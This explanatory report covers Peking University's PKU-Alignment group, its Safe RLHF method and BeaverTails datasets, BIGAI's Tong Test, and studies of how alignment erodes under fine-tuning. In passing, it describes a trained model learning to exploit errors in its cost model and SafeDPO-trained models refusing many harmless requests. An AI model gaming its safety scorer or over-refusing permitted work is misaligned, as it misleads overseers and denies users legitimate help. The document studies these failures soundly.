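# Wang Yizhou, the PKU-Alignment group and AI alignment research at Peking University

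## Who are Wang Yizhou and the PKU-Alignment team, and which institutes stand behind them?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need it because their first stage of training doesn't teach them to be helpful, or to refuse a user who asks how to make a poison. In that stage, called pre-training, a model becomes fluent and well informed by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing.

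Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard remedy. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, is trained on these choices, or preference data, to score new answers the way people would. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training gradually adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well.

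PKU-Alignment is a team at Peking University that publishes alignment methods, datasets and code. It says on its code page that it focuses on alignment techniques for language models, with the aim of making them safer and less toxic. Its leader is Yaodong Yang, an assistant professor who came to alignment from game theory. Wang Yizhou, a senior professor of computer vision, co-authored several of the team's best-known early papers (as Yizhou Wang, in Western name order).

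### Wang Yizhou

Wang earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Tsinghua University in 1996 and a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2005. He worked at Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto, from 2005 to 2007. He joined Peking University in 2007 and founded a Computer Vision and Digital Art laboratory the same year. The university's profile *Yizhou Wang* lists him as a Boya Professor, which is an endowed chair, and vice director of the Center on Frontiers of Computing Studies. An older university page, *Wang, Yizhou*, also lists him as vice director of the Institute of Digital Media since 2010 and includes a national grant for distinguished young scholars that he won in 2016.

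Wang's stated interests are computational vision, cognitive computing, medical image analysis and computational arts, but not alignment. Peking University lists a selection of his publications up to 2024, and most deal with problems such as estimating human poses from video and finding tumours in mammograms. Two of the 24 entries for 2023 and 2024 are PKU-Alignment papers: BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about harmful answers, and Safe RLHF, the group's main training method. There may be more, since the list is incomplete.

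Wang's path from vision research to these papers is fairly easy to trace. From 2018 he published on cameras that use reinforcement learning to follow a moving object, and then on teams of cameras that learn to cooperate. In 2022 he and Yang both co-wrote the paper on MATE, a benchmark in which several agents work together to keep targets covered. Its first two authors, Xuehai Pan and Mickel Liu, went on to co-write both BeaverTails and Safe RLHF. Wang had also co-written a 2016 paper on predicting subjective properties of images from crowdsourced pairwise labels, the same kind of human judgement that RLHF uses.

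Besides Yang and Wang, the remaining senior author on MATE was Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who now heads two of the institutes discussed here. Zhu probably supervised Wang's doctorate, though a record naming the supervisor is missing. *A Generative Method for Textured Motion* (Wang and Zhu, 2002), on modelling falling snow, fireworks and waterfalls in video, lists both men at Ohio State University. Zhu moved to UCLA that year, according to an author's note from the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln, and Wang finished his doctorate there three years later. Zhu co-wrote all seven papers on Wang's list from 2002 to 2005. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page *Song-Chun Zhu* lists three doctoral students, and Wang is not one of them, but the database relies on volunteers to send in names, and three would be a small number for a career as long as Zhu's. The two men have now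 been writing papers together for more than twenty years.

### Yaodong Yang and the group's authors

Yang studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and took a master's degree at Imperial College London and a doctorate at University College London. Before returning to China, he worked at the insurer American International Group, Huawei's British research arm and King's College London. He works at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence (the Institute for AI), which Zhu heads.

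Yaodong Yang's public profiles carry few dates, but their paper and citation counts indicate their order, and his listed fields change between the earlier and later profiles. Peking University's *Yaodong Yang* credits him with more than 70 papers at leading conferences and about 2,000 citations, and lists his fields as reinforcement learning, multi-agent systems and game theory, but not alignment. By 4 December 2023 the count had passed 100 papers, and his speaker profile for the Singapore Conference on AI, SCAI's *Yaodong Yang* (2023), lists alignment as one of his three areas. It also names him as head of the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab, or PAIR Lab, to which PKU-Alignment belongs. The lab has a wider remit than the team, covering decision making and strategic interaction as well as value alignment.

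A third university page, Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, lists over 4,000 citations, so it probably dates from between late 2023 and 2025. It describes Yang as executive director of a Center for AI Safety and Governance and chief scientist of a project at the university's innovation centre in Shanghai's Lin-gang district, which offers language model technology to companies in education, health care and finance. The page is promotional, and its claim that Yang's results lead the industry deserves little weight.

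The Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, written for his 2024–25 fellowship there, lists Yang's roles outside the university. He was then Chief Scientist for LLM Safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory founded in 2018. He had also led the alignment and open-source work on Baichuan 2, a language model from the Chinese company Baichuan, on a model called Pengcheng Naohai 33B, and on the HKGAI models in Hong Kong. These roles matter for judging the group's influence because they show that its leader has tuned models that other organisations built and released, as well as writing papers on how to do so.

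In machine learning papers, the first author usually did most of the work and the last is the senior researcher who directed it. BeaverTails lists Jiaming Ji first and ends with Wang and then Yang. Safe RLHF lists Josef Dai first and ends with the same two names in the same order. On MATE, the camera paper, Wang is last and Yang is third from the end, so each man takes the senior position in his own field.

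Wang's name does not appear on the later papers. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier datasets and lists Ji first and Yang last. *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which collected human preferences over long conversations that mix text and images, also lists Yang last. A paper on Western cultural bias in language models (Guoxi Zhang, Jiawei Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Ji and Yang near the end and Juntao Dai, once a junior author on BeaverTails, last. These three papers are a small sample of a large output, but they fit an account in which Wang brought seniority and some of his collaborators to the group at its start, and Yang and a core of younger researchers, above all Ji, have sustained it since.

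### BIGAI and the Tong Test

Zhu's second institute is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which he founded in 2020 on his return from the United States and still directs. The Beijing municipal government and the Ministry of Science and Technology support it. BIGAI describes itself on its *About Us* page as a non-profit with ties to Peking and Tsinghua universities. It is separate from BAAI, where Yang held his safety post, and a role at one does not imply a role at the other, though English readers easily confuse the two.

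BIGAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of human abilities, through what it calls a "small data, big tasks" approach. Most language models are instead trained on vast quantities of text for one narrow task, predicting what comes next. BIGAI looks to child development, since a toddler learns from comparatively little experience and can use what it has learnt for almost anything. In a March 2025 feature in the journal *Science*, which BIGAI reprinted as *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* ("Science reports a Chinese team's AGI breakthrough"), Zhu likened today's language models to parrots, which repeat words, and contrasted them with crows, which work out how to get what they want in the physical world. The two institutes that Zhu heads supported the feature, so it is a good source for his opinions but not for how well BIGAI's own systems perform.

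The Tong Test is an examination for AI based on this outlook. *Tong* is the Chinese word for "general" as in "general intelligence". *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper whose last two authors are Wang and Zhu, proposes putting an AI agent into a simulated three-dimensional world and watching what it does. Objects in this world obey physics, and people take part through virtual reality headsets. The paper calls for unlimited tasks, arguing that if a hundred tasks do not make a system general, a hundred and one will not either.

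To generate tasks by machine they need a definition of one. A task is a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where each φ is a set of states of the world:

φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, for i = 1, …, k}

Here s is a complete state of the simulated world, each f_i picks out one feature of it, and t_i is the value that feature must have. If the task is to fill a cup, the initial set contains every state in which the cup is empty, and the target set contains every state in which it holds water, regardless of unrelated features such as where the chairs are. Features can also be social, such as what another agent believes about where the cup is. By combining objects, features and actions, the platform can produce as many tasks as an examiner can use.

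The scoring covers five abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each has five levels, which the designers based partly on milestones in infant development. Clearing a messy table might require level 2 in vision and level 3 in both motor skills and reasoning. An agent's level in each ability is the level of the hardest task it completes.

A sixth score measures values, which sets the test apart from older benchmarks. It too has five levels, which draw on psychological theories such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The lowest levels cover physical needs and survival, followed by emotional and social values, and the highest covers the values of the group. The examiner gives the agent no instruction. In one case, a cup stands too near the edge of a table, and the examiner sees whether the agent moves it to safety. In other cases in the paper, a baby cries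 and nobody has told the agent to comfort it, or a small child asks the agent for sharp scissors and it would be wrong to simply obey.

RLHF approaches values differently, by having people judge answers to requests that someone has made. Peng and colleagues leave room for it, listing preference learning and safe reinforcement learning, both specialities of Yang's group, among the ways an agent could acquire values. They also want systems independent of the agent to constrain the tasks it sets itself, so that its conduct follows the values of society rather than those of particular people or organisations. They do not say how to establish what society's values are.

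The design has weaknesses. An agent that ignores the cup because it does not care would get the same mark for values as one that ignores it because it has learnt to wait for orders, although most people would think the second much safer. And when a system lacks an ability such as sight, the platform supplies a ready-made module, which makes it hard to tell how much of the score is due to the system itself. The paper proposes the test but reports no scores for any system. BIGAI has since built an agent to go with the test, a virtual girl aged three or four called Tong Tong.

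### How close is the tie?

PKU-Alignment and BIGAI are connected through Zhu, Yang and Wang. Zhu heads both BIGAI and the institute that employs Yang. Wang has a profile at the same institute and wrote the Tong Test paper with Zhu. Its acknowledgements thank Yang for discussions of the paper and its five levels. All three signed MATE in 2022.

There is little evidence that BIGAI funds or controls PKU-Alignment. According to Peking University, Yang has raised more than 30 million yuan for projects from the National Natural Science Foundation, the Ministry of Science and Technology, city science commissions and laboratories that the university runs jointly with companies. The university does not list BIGAI among these funders. The Tong Test paper had a grant from the National Key Research and Development Program, so the ministry supports both Yang's projects and BIGAI, but sharing a funder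 does not give either one control over the other. None of these sources shows that BIGAI has any authority over what PKU-Alignment studies or publishes. As head of the Institute for AI, Zhu is senior to Yang at the university, but this is a dean's relationship to a faculty member and is not evidence that the group's papers follow BIGAI's programme.

The group's research gives another reason for caution, because it fits BIGAI's programme awkwardly. PKU-Alignment begins its description of itself by saying that language models have "immense potential in the field of general intelligence". Peng and colleagues, including Wang, call the same models "essentially statistical models", confined to language and unable to set their own tasks. (They wrote in 2023, before developers commonly used language models as agents, and that part of their assessment is now dated.) A group that accepted the parrot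 argument would be unlikely to spend years aligning language models. PKU-Alignment's method also depends on large collections of human judgements, so it is not a small-data approach.

Yang's wider laboratory is a better match. The Berggruen Institute lists embodied AI and multi-agent learning among his subjects, and his team won a 2022 competition in dexterous manipulation. Both programmes also hold that a machine must learn values from people. Wang co-authored the Tong Test and Safe RLHF papers a few months apart, which suggests that he at least saw no contradiction between the two programmes.

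### The group among Chinese safety efforts

Chinese work on AI safety goes on in universities, state-backed laboratories and companies. Yang has been involved in all three, through Peking University, BAAI and the alignment of Baichuan's model. Like most university teams, PKU-Alignment gives away what it makes but has no power to decide how a company trains or releases a commercial system. Three of the four projects featured on its code page are general tools for safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues reward while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. Only the fourth, Safe RLHF, is specific to language models.

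Companies have that power, and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has recently set up a department to use it. On 13 October 2026 the Chinese news site The Paper reported an internal email from ByteDance's AI laboratory, Seed, announcing a Model-Alignment & Preparedness department. Yan Lin heads it and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Its staff come from the existing Responsible AI team and partly from the team behind Seed's chat products. They are to write specifications of how models should behave, run safety evaluations and alignment training, and monitor risks, including the risk that an advanced model helps someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They are also to keep AI agents within the limits users have authorised.

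Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) repeats The Paper's statement that Seed is the first frontier laboratory in China with such a department. This claim is about company structure. Chinese developers were already doing alignment training, as Yang's work on Baichuan 2 shows, though a university researcher led it in that case. Seed is putting the work under its own manager, but it also plans to cooperate more with outside researchers and independent evaluators, which could create opportunities for university teams such as Yang's.

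## How does the group's Safe RLHF method work, and what was released with it?

Ordinary RLHF asks an annotator for one overall preference between two answers, which is awkward when the more helpful answer is also the more dangerous. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organised. An annotator who prioritises safety will pick the first, and one who prioritises following instructions will pick the second. The reward model is then trained on these choices without any record of which consideration decided each one.

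PKU-Alignment collected separate judgements of which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harm judgements train a cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is. Safe RLHF then raises the reward while keeping the average cost under a limit.

### BeaverTails

The data for this came from *BeaverTails*, by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023). They used prompts that the American company Anthropic had published from its red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. They generated several answers to each prompt with Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers had made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions.

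Annotators first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm: hate speech, discrimination, violence, financial crime and theft, privacy violations, drugs and weapons, unethical but non-violent behaviour, sexual content, political controversy, misinformation about ethics, law and safety, terrorism and organised crime, self-harm, animal abuse, and child abuse. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Because annotators judged the question and answer together, a pair could be safe even if the question was bad. For example, if a user asks how to steal from a grocery shop and the model replies that stealing is illegal, the pair is safe. A filter that looked only at the question might have blocked the conversation.

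Annotators then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, they had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. An accurate recipe for methamphetamine could rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness.

The larger of the two releases has 333,963 safety labels and 361,903 comparisons on each of the two measures. Several people labelled each pair, so the dataset is less varied than it looks from these totals. It has 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, built on 16,851 prompts.

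Annotators agreed with one another 82 percent of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 62 percent of the time on which answer was more helpful and 61 percent on which was more harmless. Random choices between two answers would agree about 50 percent of the time, so the comparisons are noisy. In a direct test by Dai and colleagues, asking about helpfulness and safety separately raised agreement from 62 percent for a single overall preference to 69 percent for helpfulness and 67 percent for safety.

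The labels also come from a narrow group of about 70 college-educated annotators, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the preferences in the data. The researchers strongly influenced the labels too. For Safe RLHF, they checked at least a tenth of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90 percent of the labels they sampled.

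### The reward model and the cost model

Both models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(R(y₁, x) − R(y₂, x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and R is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent.

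The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number instead of text. Training adjusts it to minimise this loss:

L_R = −E[log σ(R(y_w, x) − R(y_l, x))]

E is the average over the dataset, y_w is the answer the annotator found more helpful, and y_l is the other answer. The loss is small when the model scores y_w well above y_l.

Comparisons alone cannot show where harm begins. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the differences, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. This does no damage to the reward model, which only has to show which answers are better, but a limit on harm needs a fixed zero. The cost model's loss therefore has an extra term that uses the safe and unsafe labels:

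L_C = −E[log σ(C(y_w, x) − C(y_l, x))] − E[log σ(s_w·C(y_w, x)) + log σ(s_l·C(y_l, x))]

In this formula the "winner", y_w, is the more harmful answer, because a higher cost means more harm. The label s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, so the extra term pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Dai and colleagues derive this term from the same Bradley-Terry formula by imagining an answer with a cost of exactly zero. A harmful answer should win against this imaginary answer, and a harmless one should lose to it. Nobody has to write the imaginary answer, because the formula uses only its cost.

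The rankings matter as well as the labels. When Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, GPT-4 judged the resulting model more harmless than the original Alpaca in at most 65 percent of comparisons. With the full cost model, the figure was 83 percent.

### Training under a limit

Once the two models are ready, the language model writes answers and learns from their scores. Dai and colleagues start from a strict goal:

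maximise E[R(y, x)], subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y

Reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee anything about every possible answer, so they replace this with a limit on the average:

maximise J_R = E[R(y, x)], subject to J_C = E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

The offset d is a safety margin that the researchers choose. If d is 3, for example, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

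They then turn the limit into a penalty by the Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under constraints:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R + λ·J_C]

The symbol θ covers the language model's parameters, and λ works as a price on harm. Training alternates between the two. It adjusts θ to get the best reward at the current price, and then adjusts the price:

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α·λ_old·J_C

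The constant α sets how fast λ changes. When the average cost is over the limit, J_C is positive and λ rises, so training penalizes harmful answers more heavily. λ falls when the average cost is under the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight.

In an invented example, answer A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −0.5, so B is less helpful but harmless. Training favours the answer with the higher value of reward minus λ times cost.

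| λ | Score of A (2 − λ) | Score of B (1 + 0.5λ) | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | A |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | Tie |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | B |

If λ starts at 0.2, the model learns to write A. The average cost then rises above zero, λ increases past 2/3, and training begins to favour B.

### The 2023 experiment

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three successive rounds, producing models they called Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the current model answered prompts, annotators judged the answers, and the team trained new reward and cost models before training the language model itself. From the second round, the researchers also red-teamed their latest model and added the attacks that worked to the prompts.

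Annotators labelled 53.08 percent of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, against 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. The team also had human judges and GPT-4 compare the models' answers side by side, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Beaver-v3 gained 364 points over Alpaca in helpfulness and 238 in harmlessness with the human judges, and 245 and 268 with GPT-4. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 238 points means winning about 80 percent of the time.

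The gain in helpfulness matters because a model can become harmless by refusing everything. But Alpaca was easy to improve because it had little safety training, and the team chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers. The team also assembled the evaluation prompts, including some from the same red-teaming that supplied the training prompts. The experiment covered single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

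The team also tested whether λ needed to change during training. They trained models on reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, using seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high multiples improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the resulting models below Safe RLHF's. Testing more closely spaced multiples might have narrowed the gap.

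Safe RLHF also required human choices. After the first round, the researchers tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3, and between rounds they changed λ's starting value and how quickly it adjusted. The method's practical advantage is that they could set a limit on harm, which is easier to interpret than a relative weight between harm and helpfulness.

### What a limit on the average gives up

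In the invented example, a model that writes A a third of the time and B otherwise has an average cost of zero. It therefore satisfies the limit with d = 0, even though a third of its answers are harmful. Harmless answers can offset harmful ones, which the original goal would have ruled out.

The offset d restores some of this protection. Setting d to 0.25 cuts A's permitted share to one in six, and setting it to 0.5 cuts the share to zero. But d only tightens the limit on the average cost, so a model can still compensate for a few very harmful answers by making the rest very safe. For example, nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 average −3, which would satisfy the limit the team used in its second and third rounds.

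The cost scores are also a model's estimates. On test data, the cost model's classification of answers as safe or unsafe matched the human label 96 percent of the time in the first round but only 85 and 86 percent in the next two. A language model trained against these scores may learn to write unsafe answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. The annotators' figure of 2.45 percent is therefore better evidence of safety than the cost scores.

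Later research has addressed both Safe RLHF's reliance on average cost and its lack of guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the average limit with a condition on the whole range of costs. The trained model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. This would catch a rise in rare but very harmful answers that an average can hide, although the condition is only as strict as the reference model is safe.

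Average costs can be badly misleading. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested simulated agents on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark that PKU-Alignment built for safe reinforcement learning. In the worst tenth of runs, costs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, even when the average across all runs met it. The gap may differ in size for language models, but Safe RLHF also limits average cost.

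Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) note in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the original algorithm came with no guarantee about how quickly it would reach a good solution. They prove such guarantees for two new algorithms. Both keep the adjustable penalty weight λ but work directly from human judgements instead of using reward and cost models, which can be wrong or overfit their data. The proofs assume that some policy stays strictly within the limit. They also assume a separate adjustable parameter for every possible response in every situation, which no real language model has. The proofs therefore support the general approach, but they don't show that the 2023 training run found the best model its limit allowed.

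An adjustable penalty also increases only after the model has exceeded the limit. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aim to keep every version of the model run during training within the limit, since people may see or even deploy those versions. They add the logarithm of the remaining safety margin to the training objective. As the margin shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without bound, which pushes the model away from the limit. They also keep each training step small enough not to cross it.

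They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with PKU-Alignment's reward and cost models standing in for human judges. The baseline, one of the two algorithms by Liu and colleagues, exceeded the limit at 43.5 percent of training steps, while the new method never exceeded it in three runs. The new method improved helpfulness less, raising the score from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the baseline. The experiment was tiny, with only eight trainable parameters. The limit also still applies to an average, so a model can count as "safe" throughout training and still give some harmful answers.

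### Code, data and models

Safe RLHF grew out of the group's broader work on safe reinforcement learning. PKU-Alignment maintains Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, a software framework for research in that field. With Safe RLHF, the group released the training code and the data from all three rounds. By July 2026 the project had about 1,600 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The group also published trained models. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver Model Card* covers the first Beaver chat model, and its *Beaver's Reward Model* covers the reward model from the third round. Both models carry non-commercial licences. The BeaverTails data has a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC 4.0) that lets anyone share and adapt it with credit for non-commercial purposes. The licence does little to stop someone from using the data to train a deliberately harmful model, a risk Ji and colleagues admit.

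Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released a larger successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, under the same licence (the conference version of the paper followed in 2025). The dataset has 265,000 question-answer pairs, 166,800 comparisons and 19 categories of harm, which now include endangering national security and disrupting public order. People and AI systems labelled it jointly.

Its main addition is a severity level for each unsafe pair, where BeaverTails had recorded only the kind of harm. Minor harm is brief, affects individuals and needs no outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and recovery takes national or international resources.

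The team also used the new dataset to test separate judgements again. After training with separate labels, a model based on Llama 2 gave answers that beat the original model's on harmlessness 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 88.6 percent after training with a single overall label. For the older Alpaca, the figures were nearly equal, at 86.5 and 86.1 percent. Separate labels also did better on helpfulness for both models. But the team used Safe RLHF with the separate labels and ordinary RLHF with the single ones, so the labels may not account for all of the difference.

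*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Wang Yizhou did not co-author, extended the method to models that take images as well as text. The team also built a matching dataset, BeaverTails-V, and a filter called Beaver-Guard-V. They found that λ could grow so large that training collapsed, so they capped it. The cap keeps training stable, but it also restricts how strongly the method can penalize a model that stays over the limit.

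They report average gains of 34.2 percent in safety and 34.3 percent in helpfulness, with GPT-4o as the judge, but individual results vary a good deal. On the group's own test set, GPT-4o rated the trained version of one model, LLaVA-1.5, more helpful than the original in 77 percent of comparisons but safer in only 58 percent. Training the same model for safety alone raised the safety figure to 96 percent.

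Other researchers have used the data, often with different training methods. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), working in Sweden and France, trained models from eight open families on PKU-SafeRLHF to compare methods that learn directly from preference data, without a reward or cost model. One of these methods, SafeDPO, relies on the kind of safety labels that the Peking University team had introduced. It reverses the annotators' choice if they preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, and discards the pair if both answers are unsafe. Models trained with SafeDPO resisted harmful requests well but also refused many harmless ones.

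Stanford AIMS's *PKU-SafeRLHF* page lists 39,994 items from the dataset in a collection for studying how to measure AI systems. The dataset *Data for: Evol-Preference* (2025) extends BeaverTails for further safety training.

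## What did the group later find about whether alignment training lasts?

The Safe RLHF tests measured how a model behaved at the end of its training. But people who download a model often train it further on their own data, a step called fine-tuning, and this can weaken its safety training even if the new data is harmless. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They found that a little further training can move an aligned model quickly back towards the behaviour it learnt in pre-training, after which the change slows. They call this tendency elasticity.

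The conference version won a best paper award at ACL 2025, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Jiaming Ji is its first author and Yaodong Yang its last. Wang Yizhou is not an author, though Kaile Wang is.

### Why a small dataset should have less hold

Elasticity consists of two behaviors. "Resistance" is a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original pattern of answers. "Rebound" is the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to that pattern faster when developers fine-tune it in the opposite direction.

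The argument starts from a link between prediction and compression. If a model predicts a text well, a computer can store that text in fewer bits, because predictable words need shorter codes. A word the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 1/2 and 4 bits for p = 1/16. Training a model to predict text better therefore also makes it a better compressor.

Ji and colleagues treat pre-training and alignment as compressing two datasets with one model. The model's capacity is limited, so it can't capture every detail of both, and it saves the most bits by fitting the larger pre-training dataset well. When later fine-tuning adds a third dataset, the fit to the small alignment dataset should worsen the most.

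Their theorem puts this as a relation between rates of change:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

D₁ is the pre-training data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ the later fine-tuning data, and the bars around each mean the size of that dataset. The paper uses γ₁ and γ₂ to measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. Θ means "in proportion to, give or take a constant factor". The relation applies when D₁ is much larger than D₂ and D₃ is much smaller.

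Suppose D₁ has 1,000,000 documents and D₂ has 10,000, so k is 100. Ignoring the constant, a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data 100 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data. If γ₂ rises by 0.5, γ₁ rises by 0.005. For both datasets, the number of documents multiplied by the change in γ is 5,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further.

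### The experiments

To test resistance, the team fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B (the number before the B is the parameter count in billions) on three datasets, covering general instructions, truthful answers and safe answers from BeaverTails. They saved each model at three points, then compared how hard it was to train an earlier version to imitate a later one (forwards) and a later version to imitate an earlier one (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Between the first and last versions of Llama2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 backwards and 0.235 forwards.

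Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the paper gives no error margins for them. The two directions also used different target answers, so part of the difference may arise because one set was easier to predict.

The rebound tests used Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B. In one task the models continued film reviews in a positive tone, and in the other they answered questions safely. Each model first learnt from 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, then from 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews, and the cost model from Safe RLHF scored safety.

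Models trained on more good examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The scores dropped steeply at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep drop to rebound and the levelling off to resistance, since by then the model was close to its pre-trained behaviour.

The effect grew with model size and the amount of pre-training. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The team found the same pattern in versions of TinyLlama saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of pre-training. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed elasticity, though the team tested it only on film reviews.

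They also reversed the order, training models on negative reviews first and positive ones second, and still found elasticity. Later training can therefore undo bad fine-tuning as well as good, so elasticity is not specifically a pull towards harmful behaviour.

### How well does the finding hold up?

Ordinary learning also produces a steep fall followed by a flat stretch, because a model often learns most from its first examples of a new task. Larger and better-trained models tend to learn new tasks faster, which might explain why they fell faster here. Faster learning does not as easily explain why the models with the most good training ended up worst.

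An outside test confirmed only part of this. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to answer safely and then trained them on unsafe answers from BeaverTails. The models quickly returned to their starting level, but ended at about the same level however long the safety training had lasted. Models first trained to misbehave improved just as readily on benign data.

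Huang and colleagues explain rebound without reference to the amount of pre-training data. In the simplest version of their theory, its strength is:

F = −π⁺c⁺ + π⁻c⁻

Here π⁺ is the chance that the model gives an aligned answer and π⁻ is the chance that it doesn't. The values c⁺ and c⁻ measure how concentrated each kind of answer is on a few wordings. If a model gives aligned answers 90 percent of the time and both concentrations are 0.5, F is −0.40, a pull away from alignment. If its answers are more varied, with both concentrations at 0.2, F is only −0.16. Consistent with this, models in the experiments that had learnt safety from more varied examples became safer and lost that safety more slowly.

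The researchers also repeated the original training on models whose behaviour had fallen back to the starting level. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearnt. Some trace of the alignment training must therefore have survived, which a pull towards pre-training can't explain on its own.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that safety training often remains in the model after harmless fine-tuning has disrupted it. This finding bears on the most obvious rival explanation, ordinary forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had weakened a model's refusals, ten safety examples were enough to restore them, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. The paper's explanation is that the model can still recognise a harmful request, but fine-tuning has disturbed the link between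 recognising it and refusing.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) predicts that damage to safety starts slowly and speeds up, whereas Ji and colleagues saw a fast start and a slowdown. Under its account, training on an unrelated task, such as mathematics, would barely affect safety at first but would gradually drift into the parts of the model that safety depends on. Early in training, the damage would grow at least with the fourth power of time, so doubling the time multiplies this minimum by 16. Both accounts could be right in their own settings, because Ji and colleagues trained models on the direct opposite of what they had learned earlier, not on an unrelated task.

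The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiments. It assumes that the datasets are independent and follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, which the authors call their main theoretical limitation. It also describes a model that fits all three datasets at once, while real models are trained on them in sequence. And it doesn't readily explain rebound, because ten times more alignment data would cut k from 100 to 10, which should make alignment relatively more durable.

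The paper also has a problem with a sign. It defines γ₁ and γ₂ by subtracting the ordinary compression rate from a constant, so a higher value should mean better compression, but it treats a higher value as worse. Taken literally, the theorem implies that later fine-tuning improves the model's fit to both datasets.

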